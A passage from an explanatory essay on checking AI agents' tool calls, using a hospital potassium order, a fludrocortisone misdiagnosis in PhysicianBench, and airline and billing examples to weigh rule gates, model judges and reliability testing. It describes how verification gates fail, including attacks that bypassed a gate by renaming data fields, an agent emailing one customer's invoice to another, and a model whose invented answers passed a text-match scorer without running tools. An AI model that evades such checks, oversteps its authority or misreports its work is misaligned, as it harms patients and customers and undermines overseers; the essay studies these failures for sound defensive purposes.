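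The scores were also less dependable for some diseases than for others. With the larger Qwen3-30B and the extra checks, the error rate among the half of cases with the highest confidence scores was 3.7% for diverticulitis but 28.3% for pancreatitis. Zhang and colleagues warn that guidelines may be flawed or out of date, and a judge that follows an old guideline will give wrong answers with high confidence. They tested the method only on diagnoses, so nobody knows how well it would check a drug order.

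A calibrated judge can also avoid the problem of recovery by picking the best of the agent's several attempts at a case before anyone acts on it. With 16 attempts per patient, this raised Qwen3-30B's accuracy from 58.9% to 78.3%, compared with 70.0% for picking the most common answer. For the potassium order, the software could have the model draft several orders and submit only the one the judge rates highest. The unsubmitted drafts do no harm, but if the model misreads the request every time, all the drafts will be wrong.

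Three clinicians reviewed 50 of the runs along with the system's scores. They rated the system's overall usefulness at 4.67 out of 5 and said the scores helped them see where to look. The study did not test whether the clinicians caught more errors with the system than without it.

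## Which errors can be written as a check

Every check compares a tool call with a reference, such as a schema, a patient's record, a solver's output or a guideline. If the reference lacks the fact that matters, the check passes wrong calls along with right ones. The two views differ first on how much of a field's knowledge people can encode for software to use in this comparison.

*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) defines two ways a written rule can differ from what a person intended. Let $I$ be the set of actions the person intends to permit, and $R$ the set the written rule permits. The rule is sound if $R \subseteq I$, meaning it permits nothing unintended, and complete if $I \subseteq R$, meaning it blocks nothing intended. A limit of 100 mEq on potassium orders is unsound because it permits 40 mEq when the right dose is 30. The airline's baggage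 gate was incomplete because it blocked 40 changes the agent should have made.

The difference between $R$ and $I$ is the specification gap. No program can measure it, because only the person knows $I$. Tests can reveal differences between the two sets, but they cannot show that none remain.

### What a checker needs to know

Errors differ in how much information a checker needs to detect them.

| Information needed | Example of an error | Suitable checker |
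|---|---|---|
| The call alone | A dose of "thirty", or 300 mEq where no order may exceed 100 | A schema |
| Current data | 40 mEq for a patient whose level is 3.2 | A gate that reads the lab result |
| Earlier calls | An email that contains data from another customer's case | A rule that uses the log of calls |
| The user's intent | A drug order when the clinician wanted a repeat test | The clinician, or a judge that reads the request |
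| Expert judgement | A drug for a disease that the patient does not have | A specialist |

Ordinary code can catch the errors in the first three rows, and many written policies consist largely of rules that code can enforce. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) examined the policies in three agent benchmarks and found that simple checks could enforce many of their requirements, for example by blocking every other tool until the customer has logged in. A developer can then delete such a rule from the prompt, or keep it there so that the agent gets the call right the first time. The paper acknowledges that this result depends on the researchers' own judgement of what such checks can do. Benchmark policies also tend to be tidier than a hospital's guidelines.

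An error can move up the table if someone records the missing information. If the clinician ticks "repeat test" or "replace potassium" on a form, a gate can compare the agent's call with the tick. Some expert judgement is also published as scoring rules. *Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) used one for appendicitis to flag overconfident diagnoses in a few fictional cases. When findings were missing, the program gave a range of possible scores, and a range of 3 to 8 was too wide to support a diagnosis.

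### An email with another customer's invoice

Suppose an agent handles billing complaints from two customers, then emails the second customer the first customer's invoice. The email passes a schema check because the address is valid, the body is text, and the attachment is a real file. It also passes a check of the agent's credentials because the company allows the agent to read invoices and send email.

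Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that an agent needs both a valid credential and authorisation from the person in charge for the particular action and task. They recommend tracking who gave authority to whom separately from where each piece of content came from and may go. In the example, the agent has the authority to send email, but the invoice came from another customer's case.

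A harness could enforce this by labelling each tool result with the case it belongs to and rejecting an email whose attachment is labelled with a different case. Labels work less well for the body of the email. If the model copies an address from the old invoice, the harness has to search the body for it, and a search for exact matches won't find text the model has paraphrased.

### A wrong diagnosis from the right records

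Medicine has harder cases. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks based on real cases in which a primary care doctor had asked a specialist for advice. The agent works in a simulated record system with de-identified, slightly altered patient data, where it can search the record, prescribe drugs, order tests and referrals, and write notes. A task requires 27 tool calls on average.

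In one task, a 69-year-old woman with adrenal insufficiency reports fatigue and unstable blood pressure. Her body makes too little cortisol, so she takes hydrocortisone to replace it. In the primary form of the disease, the adrenal glands fail and usually also stop making aldosterone, a hormone that regulates salt, so many patients need a second drug, fludrocortisone. In the secondary form, the adrenal glands lack a signal from the pituitary gland but still make aldosterone. Fludrocortisone is not indicated for these patients and can cause high blood pressure, low potassium and fluid overload.

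The agent, Claude Opus 4.6, retrieved the right records, including a clinic note with a diagnosis of secondary disease, attributed to steroid eye drops and opioid use. The agent called this note "very informative", but then classified the disease as primary in its plan, partly because of a high level of renin, an enzyme that helps control blood pressure. It recommended starting fludrocortisone at 0.1 mg a day.

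The published run shows only this recommendation and no order for the drug. If the agent had placed the order, the usual checks could all have passed it:

- The schema requires a drug, a dose and a frequency, and all three would be valid.
- A dose gate would find that 0.1 mg a day is an ordinary dose of fludrocortisone.
- A rule that the agent must read the patient's diagnoses, drugs and lab results before prescribing would be satisfied, because it had read them all.
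- A read-back would find exactly the order that the agent had sent.

The mistake was in inferring the diagnosis from the records, a step that none of these checks covers. A judge that saw the clinic note might have noticed the contradiction, although misreported facts were the errors Ghafouri's judges missed most often.

With hindsight, an engineer could write a rule that rejects fludrocortisone unless the patient's list of diagnoses contains primary adrenal insufficiency. That rule would have blocked this order. But this patient's list contained only "adrenal insufficiency, unspecified", and the word "secondary" appeared only in the note's text. The rule would also block the drug for patients who have the primary form but whose doctors chose the unspecified code.

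A cruder rule could send any order for a drug that raises blood pressure to a pharmacist if the patient has hypertension. That rule would also have stopped this order, because hypertension was on her list, but it would not protect a similar patient with normal blood pressure.

### How the agents scored and where they failed

Liu and colleagues tested 12 models, three times on each task. The table gives the results for some of them. A run succeeds only if the agent completes the whole task.

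| Model | Success in a single run | Success in all three runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46.3% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.7% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 29.3% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.7% | 13% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, the best open-weight model | 18.7% | 6% |
| Grok-4.20, the lowest scorer | 5.3% | 1% |

These models date from spring 2026 or earlier, so current ones may score higher. Liu and colleagues also divided the tasks into 670 checkpoints and sorted the failed checkpoints by type. The last column of the next table comes from their closer comparison of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

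| Type of checkpoint | Share of failures, average of 12 models | Share of failures, GPT-5.5 | Common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical reasoning | 50.4% | 42.5% | Incomplete reasoning or a missed detail |
| Action execution | 18.8% | 19.4% | The note names an action that the agent never orders |
| Documentation | 18.4% | 28.1% | An error carried over from an earlier step |
| Data retrieval | 12.4% | 10.0% | A search that the agent never made |

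Code could catch some of the reasoning failures, which account for half of all failures. Some reasoning checkpoints require a clinical score, such as a patient's risk of stroke, which a program can recompute from the record. If the agent has to list its planned orders in a structured form, software can also easily detect many of the failed actions by comparing the list with the record. But many documentation failures result from faulty reasoning earlier in the task, so a check on the finished note may come too late to find the cause.

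Outright wrong conclusions were rare in both models. More often, the agent left out a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning. A program can require every plan to include a monitoring section, but it usually cannot check whether the monitoring suits the patient. The adrenal case is a clear example of an error that ordinary checks miss, but it is not a typical failure.

Judging whether something is missing can also take expertise. Liu and colleagues fault the agent in the adrenal case for not ordering an urgent cardiology referral. The published part of its plan includes a referral, but only if the patient's blood pressure is still poorly controlled after four to six weeks.

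### A bound on wrongly allowed actions

Some wrong actions will get through even where rules can be written. *Hallucination as Exploit* (Zhang, Zheng and Yang, 2026) shows how to bound the risk for agents that work from screenshots, documents and web pages. These agents may misread an invoice or treat a false claim on a page as true.

In one system, each kind of action has a list of conditions. For an email, the recipient must be trusted, the content must match what the user asked for, and the attachment must be allowed. The model can propose the email, but nothing it writes counts as evidence that these conditions hold. Separate programs examine the page and issue certificates for the conditions they can confirm. A gate allows the email only if every condition has an accepted certificate.

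An unsupported claim can then lead to an allowed action in only three ways. The list may lack a condition that matters, something may bypass the gate, or a checker may accept a condition that has no support. The chance that at least one of these happens is at most the sum of their separate chances, so

$$\Pr[\text{wrongly allowed}] \le \delta_{\text{schema}} + \delta_{\text{impl}} + \sum_{p \in U} \epsilon_p.$$

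Here $\delta_{\text{schema}}$ is the chance of a missing condition, $\delta_{\text{impl}}$ is the chance of a bypass, $U$ is the set of listed conditions that lack support, and $\epsilon_p$ is the chance that the checker for condition $p$ accepts it despite the lack of support.

The figures below are invented for an email that meets none of its three conditions.

| Source of error | Chance |
|---|---|
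| A missing condition | 2.0% |
| A bypass of the gate | 0.1% |
| False acceptance of the recipient | 0.2% |
| False acceptance of the content | 0.5% |
| False acceptance of the attachment | 0.2% |
| Upper bound on a wrongly allowed email | 3.0% |

Perfect checkers would lower the bound to 2.1%. Halving the chance of a missing condition instead would lower it to 2.0%. The bound overstates the risk from the checkers, because the gate allows this email only if the checkers wrongly accept all three conditions. A missing condition is therefore an even larger part of the real risk than the table shows.

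Zhang and colleagues' measurements also suggest that the list of conditions needs the most care. After they strengthened the checkers, none of 1,700 attacks in 17 categories got past the gate. But in a separate stress test, 428 of 600 attacks succeeded when the attacker could remove or rename the data fields that the software relied on.

GPT-5.4 drafted conditions for 12 more tools to test whether a model could write the lists. It recovered 46% of the 50 conditions that experts had defined, or 88% under looser matching. Recovery rose to 100% after the researchers used simulated attacks to find gaps and an expert approved the result. The approval took the expert less than a minute per tool. But the comparison was with the experts' list, so it could not reveal conditions that the experts had also missed.

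In the adrenal case, the missing condition would be that the patient has the primary form of the disease. If a hospital adds this condition for fludrocortisone, it also needs a checker that can find the diagnosis in free-text notes. The risk is then that the checker gets the diagnosis wrong.

### Having a model write the rules

As in MENTOR, a language model can translate an organisation's policy documents into formal rules. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) sets two conditions for this translation. The rules must include every relevant requirement in the document (coverage), and some requirement in the document must justify each rule (faithfulness). The paper's system splits the document into numbered requirements and links each one to its rules, which exposes any requirement or rule without a counterpart. It also compares the rules' decisions with those of a language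 model that reads the original policy. The paper acknowledges that this comparison only shows whether the rules agree with that model's reading.

A rule translated from natural language, like a tool call, can have a valid format and the wrong meaning. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) uses a grammar to ensure that every completed translation compiles, and reports that the remaining errors are misreadings of the original text. One check translates each rule back into ordinary language and has a model compare it with the original sentence. It found 26 of 31 errors, or 24 when the comparing model came from a different model family. The errors it missed stay close to the original wording but drop a condition or name the wrong object. The tests mainly use errors inserted on purpose, and real policies may be longer and less regular than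 the benchmark texts.

*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) adds a second formalisation. It translates the formal rule back into ordinary language, formalises that text, and checks whether the two formal versions are equivalent. The test covered 227 rules from two Texas legal codes. By an automatic measure, rules that failed the check had drifted 1.4 to 2.5 times more in meaning than rules that passed.

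A pass is weaker evidence than a failure. If the first translation drops a condition, the text made from it will probably lack that condition too, and so will the second formal version. The two formal versions then match even though both are wrong, so somebody still has to compare the result with the original sentence.

Sometimes the formal language cannot express the sentence. The access-control system in the extraction study enforces duties stated with "must" only as permissions. In such a system, a rule that a nurse must record each dose would become a rule that a nurse may record it. The translation would compile, but the system would not detect a missing entry.

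Translation therefore moves much of the uncertainty from individual calls to the writing of the rules. This is often worthwhile because a pharmacist can review a few dozen rules once, each beside the sentence it came from, instead of reviewing thousands of orders. But an error in a rule affects every call the rule covers.

The best model to use as translator varies by task, so a hospital cannot avoid the review by choosing the best one. Anand and colleagues had several models write the rules for a Llama 3.1 agent. With rules by GPT-5.5, the agent had a 47% chance of succeeding three times in a row on operations tasks and a 9% chance on retail tasks. With rules by Claude Opus 5, the chances were 38% on operations tasks and 28% on retail tasks.

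### Who covers the rest

People who favour training can fairly argue that it is the better way to address errors that nobody knows how to check in code. In the adrenal case, the most direct remedy is a model that reads the note correctly. Liu and colleagues' results give this view some support, because GPT-5.5 had fewer failures of every kind they compared than Claude Opus 4.6, including kinds that are hard to express as rules.

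The reason for GPT-5.5's lead gives less support to relying on training alone. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 searched the records more thoroughly than Claude Opus 4.6, making 42 tool calls per task against 25, and covered the required items more consistently. They found no gap in clinical knowledge between the two models. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes contradicted the chart. For example, it said a patient was not taking a type of stomach medicine that the record listed. A program can catch that error by looking up the patient's drugs.

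People who favour verification reply that a system should refuse an action it cannot check, or send it to a person. Besides allowing or blocking actions, Zhang and colleagues' gate can therefore ask first when the evidence is incomplete but the action is reversible. They also advise keeping human confirmation for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders, even with the gate. They did not measure how often people notice a bad action when asked to confirm it.

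The value of a confirmation depends on who gives it. As Yin points out, approval shows that someone authorised an action, not that the action is correct. The clinician who asked about potassium can say whether they wanted a drug or a repeat test. But a primary care doctor who asked a specialist because they were unsure of the right treatment may approve fludrocortisone without knowing that it is wrong.

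Whether the doctor catches the mistake also depends on what the doctor sees. A request to approve 0.1 mg of fludrocortisone, with the agent's confident argument about renin, gives the doctor little reason to object. The doctor is much more likely to catch the mistake if the line from the clinic note containing the word "secondary" appears beside the request.

Sending cases to people takes up a lot of specialists' time when most of the cases need expert judgement. Every PhysicianBench task began as a question to a specialist, so a system that referred all the difficult ones would return much of the work to the specialist. Refusing to act also makes a patient with worsening symptoms wait. A hospital could reduce both the specialist's work and the patient's wait by having the agent gather the records and draft the plan, then ask an endocrinologist only whether the disease is primary or secondary.

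## Whether better models will make errors rare enough

Models are getting better at using tools. On the airline tasks without gates, gpt-5.2 succeeded about twice as often as gpt-4o-mini. If this continues, wrong calls could become so rare that checking every call does more harm than good. Whether that happens depends on how low the error rate has to be, and on whether anyone can tell that a model has reached that rate.

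### Small error rates over many calls

If a task needs $n$ calls and each is independently right with probability $p$, all of them are right with probability $p^n$.

| Chance that one call is right | 5 calls | 20 calls | 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |
| 99.99% | 99.95% | 99.8% | 99% |

Both sides can cite this table. A model that gets 99% of calls right sounds reliable but fails nearly one in five tasks of 20 calls. With a tenth as many errors, it would fail only one in 50.

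The formula assumes that one wrong call ruins the task, but agents sometimes recover. Gurram looked at 277 tasks that models completed correctly in a clean run and that produced no validation errors when run with a wrong argument. The wrong argument made 186 of them fail, but the agents still completed the other third correctly. If agents recovered from a third of their wrong calls, a task of 20 calls at 99% each would succeed 87% of the time instead of 82%. Gurram tested older models, and newer ones may recover more often. But recovery only helps if the agent can undo the mistake, and it often can't undo a drug order.

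### Failures that cluster

The formula also wrongly assumes that errors are independent. In the airline study, gpt-4o-mini succeeded in 29.6% of runs. If every task had that same chance of success, the model would almost never have succeeded five times in a row. The table compares that prediction with what Reddy and colleagues found.

| Runs that must all succeed | If every task were equally hard | Observed |
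|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.6% | 29.6% |
| 2 | 8.8% | 16.8% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 11.6% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 9.2% |
| 5 | 0.23% | 8.0% |

The observed figures are higher because the model nearly always succeeds on some tasks and nearly always fails on others. After one success on a task, another run has a 57% chance of success (16.8/29.6), and after four successes the chance is 87%.

Stronger models show the same pattern. The next table uses results from repeated runs on the specialist medical tasks in PhysicianBench and on the airline tasks that Anand and colleagues used to test MENTOR. None of these agents had a verification layer.

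| Model and tasks | Success in a single run | If every task were equally hard | All runs succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, PhysicianBench, 3 runs | 46.3% | 10% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, PhysicianBench, 3 runs | 29.3% | 3% | 18% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, airline, 5 runs | 67% | 14% | 55% |

Clustering partly supports the view that models will become reliable enough, because it leaves more tasks free of errors for the same average error rate. If a hospital could identify the kinds of order its agent always gets right, it could check those less.

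But a low average error rate can also hide a group of patients for whom the agent is usually wrong. Suppose it gets 990 of 1,000 potassium orders right, and the other 10 are all for patients with kidney disease, who often need a smaller dose. The error rate is 1% overall but could be close to 100% for those patients. Running the agent again or taking a majority vote across several runs would not help those patients.

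Success also varies widely between fields. GPT-5.2 scored 89.9% on τ²-bench's retail and telecom tasks and 61.2% on its airline tasks, but only about 25% on the banking tasks of *τ³-Bench*. The tests used different software, which explains some of the variation.

Newer models will probably do better. GPT-5.5 failed 53.7% of its PhysicianBench runs, and if each new generation halved the failure rate, it would take 13 generations to get below 1 in 10,000. Many of those failures were omissions in very hard tasks, so the failure rate for routine orders would start much lower. If it started at 1%, getting below 1 in 10,000 would take seven generations.

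### Scores that depend on the test

A trend in scores is informative only if the scores measure the models rather than the details of the test. In *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) ran small open-weight models on the Berkeley leaderboard and changed one detail of the test at a time. Single-turn scores were fairly stable, but multi-turn scores changed considerably.

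| Detail changed | Effect on multi-turn scores |
|---|---|
| Random seed, over ten seeds | Up to about 3% |
| Conversation stored as separate messages, or pasted into one | 6 to 8% |
| Earlier reasoning kept in the context, or deleted | 2 to 5% |
| A few sentences added to the system prompt | As much as some gains from reinforcement learning |

When two models are tested in separate reports, a difference in their scores may therefore come from how each test stored the conversation. Liu and colleagues consider leaderboard rankings for multi-turn tasks unreliable unless everyone uses the same settings. The models tested had 3 to 8 billion parameters, so the effects may be smaller on frontier models.

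The choice of scorer can matter far more. Gurram scored the same 306 runs of Gemini-2.0-Flash in two ways. A text match, which accepted an answer if it shared certain words with the reference, gave a score of 63.4%. A program that checked which calls had run, and whether the answer matched their results, gave 5.6%. The model had executed no tool in 94% of the runs, but its invented answers mentioned the right city or event. Across seven models, the two scorers produced almost unrelated rankings.

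The answer key can be wrong too. In 360 of 945 tasks, the sequence of calls that the benchmark stored as correct contradicted the user's request, so Gurram had to derive the right calls from the request. With errors this common, the benchmark can still distinguish a 30% success rate from a 60% one, but not 99.9% from 99.99%.

### How many clean trials it takes

Suppose a hospital wants evidence that fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its agent's potassium orders are wrong. If the true error rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no errors in $n$ independent orders is $(1-p)^n$. To be 95% confident that the rate is below $p$, the hospital needs enough clean orders to bring that chance down to 5%:

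$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1 in 10,000, the hospital needs to test 30,000 orders without a single error. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives the same figure, and 46,000 for 99% confidence. If one order in the test is wrong, the hospital needs about 47,000 orders in total to support the same claim with 95% confidence.

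Public benchmarks are far too small to show that errors are rare enough. Passing all 300 MedAgentBench tasks would show only that a model's error rate is probably below 1%, and passing all 50 airline tasks would show only that it is probably below 6%. Running each airline task five times gives 250 results, but because failures cluster by task, these results provide much less information than 250 different tasks would.

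According to Ladkin and Littlewood, the rule holds only if the trials are independent, the tester detects every failure without false alarms, and the test inputs have exactly the same distribution as those in future use, not just a similar one. Some critical software, for example, has a maintenance mode switched on by a particular combination of inputs. If that combination never occurred in the operating history but occurs now and then in a new application, the software will keep failing there despite its perfect record.

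Hidden dependencies cause similar surprises. In another of their examples, a developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly.

A hospital's inputs change all the time, such as when the laboratory adopts a new report format or the pharmacy adds a drug. An agent that has handled 30,000 orders without an error still has no track record with the changed inputs.

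### The rates that a safety standard demands

Industries that run dangerous machinery have had to decide how rare failures must be. Their main general standard, IEC 61508, covers electronic safety functions, such as a system that shuts down a reactor when the pressure is too high. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026) describes the standard's four safety integrity levels (SILs). Each level sets a limit on failures, which depends on whether the function acts less than once a year or more often.

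| Level | Failures per demand, if needed less than once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, if needed more often |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |

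The standard gives an idea of scale, although it doesn't apply to a hospital's ordering agent. An agent that places 100 potassium orders a day places about 417,000 in 100,000 hours, or 11 years. To meet even the weakest hourly limit, it could make no more than one dangerous mistake in that time. Showing this by testing would take about 1.25 million orders without a dangerous mistake.

Industrial plants don't need the system that runs them to be this reliable. A control system operates the process, and a separate safety function intervenes when something goes wrong. The accident rate is the rate at which the safety function is needed multiplied by the chance that it fails. In Lundteigen's example, the safety function is needed once a year and fails once in 200 demands, so there is one accident every 200 years on average. For the potassium order, the model corresponds to the control system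 and the gate to the safety function. Fewer dangerous orders get through when a better model sends fewer to the gate or a better gate stops a larger share of them.

According to Lundteigen, the current edition of the standard, from 2010, does not permit AI in safety functions. A trained system's behaviour comes from its data rather than from an explicit specification, and engineers can't review it as they would ordinary code. A gate written in code could in principle qualify, but a language model acting as a judge could not. This may change, because the standards bodies published a technical report in 2024 that suggests ways to use AI in safety systems, and they are working on a formal standard.

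### The limits of testing

Testing whether a system meets the strictest limits on failure rates would take impractically long. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. On average, it would run for about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, between failures. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait about 114 years on average to see one failure.

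Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, ask what a period without failures says about the future. If a program has run for $t_0$ hours without failing, and the tester knows nothing else about it, the chance that it runs for another $t$ hours is

$$R(t) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

After 1,000 hours without an error, the chance of another 1,000 without one is only 50%. A tester who wants the same chance of a billion error-free hours must first observe a billion, or start with strong evidence of another kind.

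They also found that further gains in reliability take more testing as reliability rises. In tests of a command and control system, the average time between failures grew about 3.6 times while the total testing time grew nearly 12 times. Testers tend to find and repair the faults that cause frequent errors first, so the remaining faults rarely cause errors and are hard to find. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

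*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that one part of the IEC 61508 standard recommends statistical testing, even though another part states that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### Where the comparison with language models breaks

These results come from flight controls and similar systems. A hospital's task is in some ways easier because its target is much less extreme. A large test could measure an error rate of 1 in 10,000 orders. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that measuring software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in every case.

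Hospital orders also arrive slowly, and a simulated order takes little time to run. Butler and Finelli acknowledge that this greatly reduces testing time. If each test takes a tenth of a second, testing in their example would take 1.14 million years for a system that receives ten inputs a second, but only 1.32 years for one that receives an input a day. A developer can also run thousands of copies of a model at once.

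Diminishing returns may not apply to language models in the same way either. Engineers fix ordinary software one fault at a time, but a new model can remove many kinds of error at once, so the old debugging data can't show that progress on rare errors will be slow.

In other ways, language models are harder to test. Butler and Finelli note that a tester has to decide whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than producing it. If a pharmacist needed one minute per order, reviewing 30,000 orders would take 500 hours. An automatic scorer is faster, but its mistakes carry over into the test results.

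A model may also respond differently to the same input. Gurram ran gpt-4o-mini twice on the same tasks with the randomness setting at zero, and about 15% of the right-or-wrong labels differed between the two runs.

The most serious difficulty is that each new model needs fresh evidence of its reliability, so the improvement that optimists rely on also makes it harder to show that a model is good enough. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even a small repair can introduce a new fault, so a tester needs a long run without failures before trusting the repaired program. Replacing a model is a much bigger change than a repair. At 100 orders a day, a hospital would take 300 days to collect 30,000 trials, and if the developer withdrew the model before then, the hospital would have to start again.

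A gate doesn't change when the model does, and it can be small enough to test completely. An engineer can run the potassium gate's dose calculation on every lab value from 1.0 to 9.9, in steps of 0.1, in less than a second. This shows that the calculation follows the hospital's rule for all of those values, though not that the rule is right.

### People and checks also make mistakes

Optimists can reply that no hospital meets this standard today. Clinicians also order wrong doses, and they don't have to write 30,000 perfect orders before they are allowed to prescribe. Littlewood and Strigini make a similar point about robotic surgery. Because human surgeons are known to fail quite often, a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk to patients, and it could operate where surgeons can't.

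This is a good argument against demanding perfection, but the comparison has to include the checks on the doctor's work. A pharmacist may already check a doctor's orders, and the ordering software may reject some doses. If the hospital removed those checks when a model took over, it would be comparing a checked doctor with an unchecked model. For a fair comparison, the hospital needs to count the wrong orders that reach patients in each case, using the same definition of a wrong order and similar patients. It also needs to look at how the errors are spread, because a single model can repeat one mistake in every ward, while several doctors may each make different ones.

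Optimists also have a precedent for trusting a new technology. Lundteigen recounts that in the 1980s many engineers doubted whether programmable controllers belonged in safety systems, because software was harder to understand than wired relays and its faults could stay hidden. Industry later adopted them widely by developing methods and standards for building and checking them. The precedent therefore gives more support to the optimists' conclusion that language models can be trusted than to their argument that better models will make errors rare enough.

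The optimists' best argument is that checks also make mistakes. 95% of the blocks by the airline's baggage gate were wrong, and MedGuard made some models' records less safe. Even a good check becomes less useful as the model improves, because it has fewer errors to catch but can still block just as many correct orders by mistake.

It is possible to work out when a check stops being worthwhile. Suppose a model gets a share $e$ of orders wrong. A check catches a share $s$ of the wrong orders and blocks a share $f$ of the right ones, and a wrong order does $R$ times as much harm as a needless block. When errors are rare, the check does more good than harm as long as

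$$e > \frac{f}{sR}.$$

The table assumes that the check catches 90% of wrong orders and that a wrong order is 100 times as harmful as a needless block.

| Right orders the check blocks | The check does more harm than good if the model's error rate is below |
|---|---|
| 7% | 1 in 1,300 |
| 1% | 1 in 9,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 90,000 |
| None | Never |

The optimists are therefore right about noisy checks. A judge that blocks 7% of correct orders, about the rate in Ghafouri's study, would start to do net harm well before the model reached an error rate of 1 in 10,000. If a wrong action were no worse than a needless block, as with some bookings, the same judge would do net harm once the model's error rate fell below about 8%. Sending flagged cases to a person reduces the harm of a false alarm, so the judge remains useful at lower error rates.

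An accurate gate blocks almost no correct orders if its rule is right and its data is current, so a hospital has little reason to remove it even if its model is excellent. A hospital that wanted to remove a gate with a 0.1% false alarm rate would have to show that its model's error rate was below 1 in 90,000, which would take about 270,000 trials without an error.

### When two layers multiply

If a model gets 1 in 100 orders wrong, and a check misses 1 in 100 wrong orders, only 1 order in 10,000 is wrong and approved. The main attraction of a second layer is that a tester can establish each rate with a few hundred trials, instead of the 30,000 needed to measure the combined rate directly. But the check's miss rate must be measured on the kinds of mistake this model makes.

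The danger is that both layers find the same cases hard. Suppose that case $x$ has a chance $a(x)$ of defeating the model and a chance $b(x)$ of defeating the check. If the two fail independently on any given case, then across all cases

$$\Pr[\text{both fail}] = \bar{a}\,\bar{b} + \text{Cov}(a, b),$$

where $\bar{a}$ and $\bar{b}$ are the average failure rates. The covariance is positive when the cases that are hard for the model are also hard for the check.

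Suppose 99% of orders are easy, and the model and the check each fail on 0.1% of them. The other 1% are hard, and the model and the check each fail on half of them. Each then fails on about 0.6% of all orders. Multiplying these two averages suggests that both fail on 1 order in 28,000, but the true figure is 1 in 400, because nearly all of the joint failures are on the hard orders.

Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson that produced 27 versions of the same program and ran them on a million inputs. On average a version failed on 0.07% of inputs, but versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that separately built programs can fail together because some inputs are harder than others. The two still found that using several versions improves reliability, though by much less than multiplying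 their failure rates would suggest.

In Ghafouri's clinical study, the six language-model judges tended to miss the same errors, so a majority vote among them added little. But the majority vote and the rule-based checker together caught 97% of errors. They would have caught about 96% if their misses had been unrelated, so their failure rates did roughly multiply.

A hospital can't easily confirm this for very rare errors. Butler and Finelli show that measuring how often two layers fail together takes about as much testing as measuring the whole system. The hospital therefore has to judge from the design whether the layers could fail for the same reason. A gate that reads the lab result from the database and computes the dose in code has little in common with a language model. But both rely on the lab result, so if the laboratory puts the wrong patient's name on a blood sample, the model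 will order the wrong dose and the gate will approve it.
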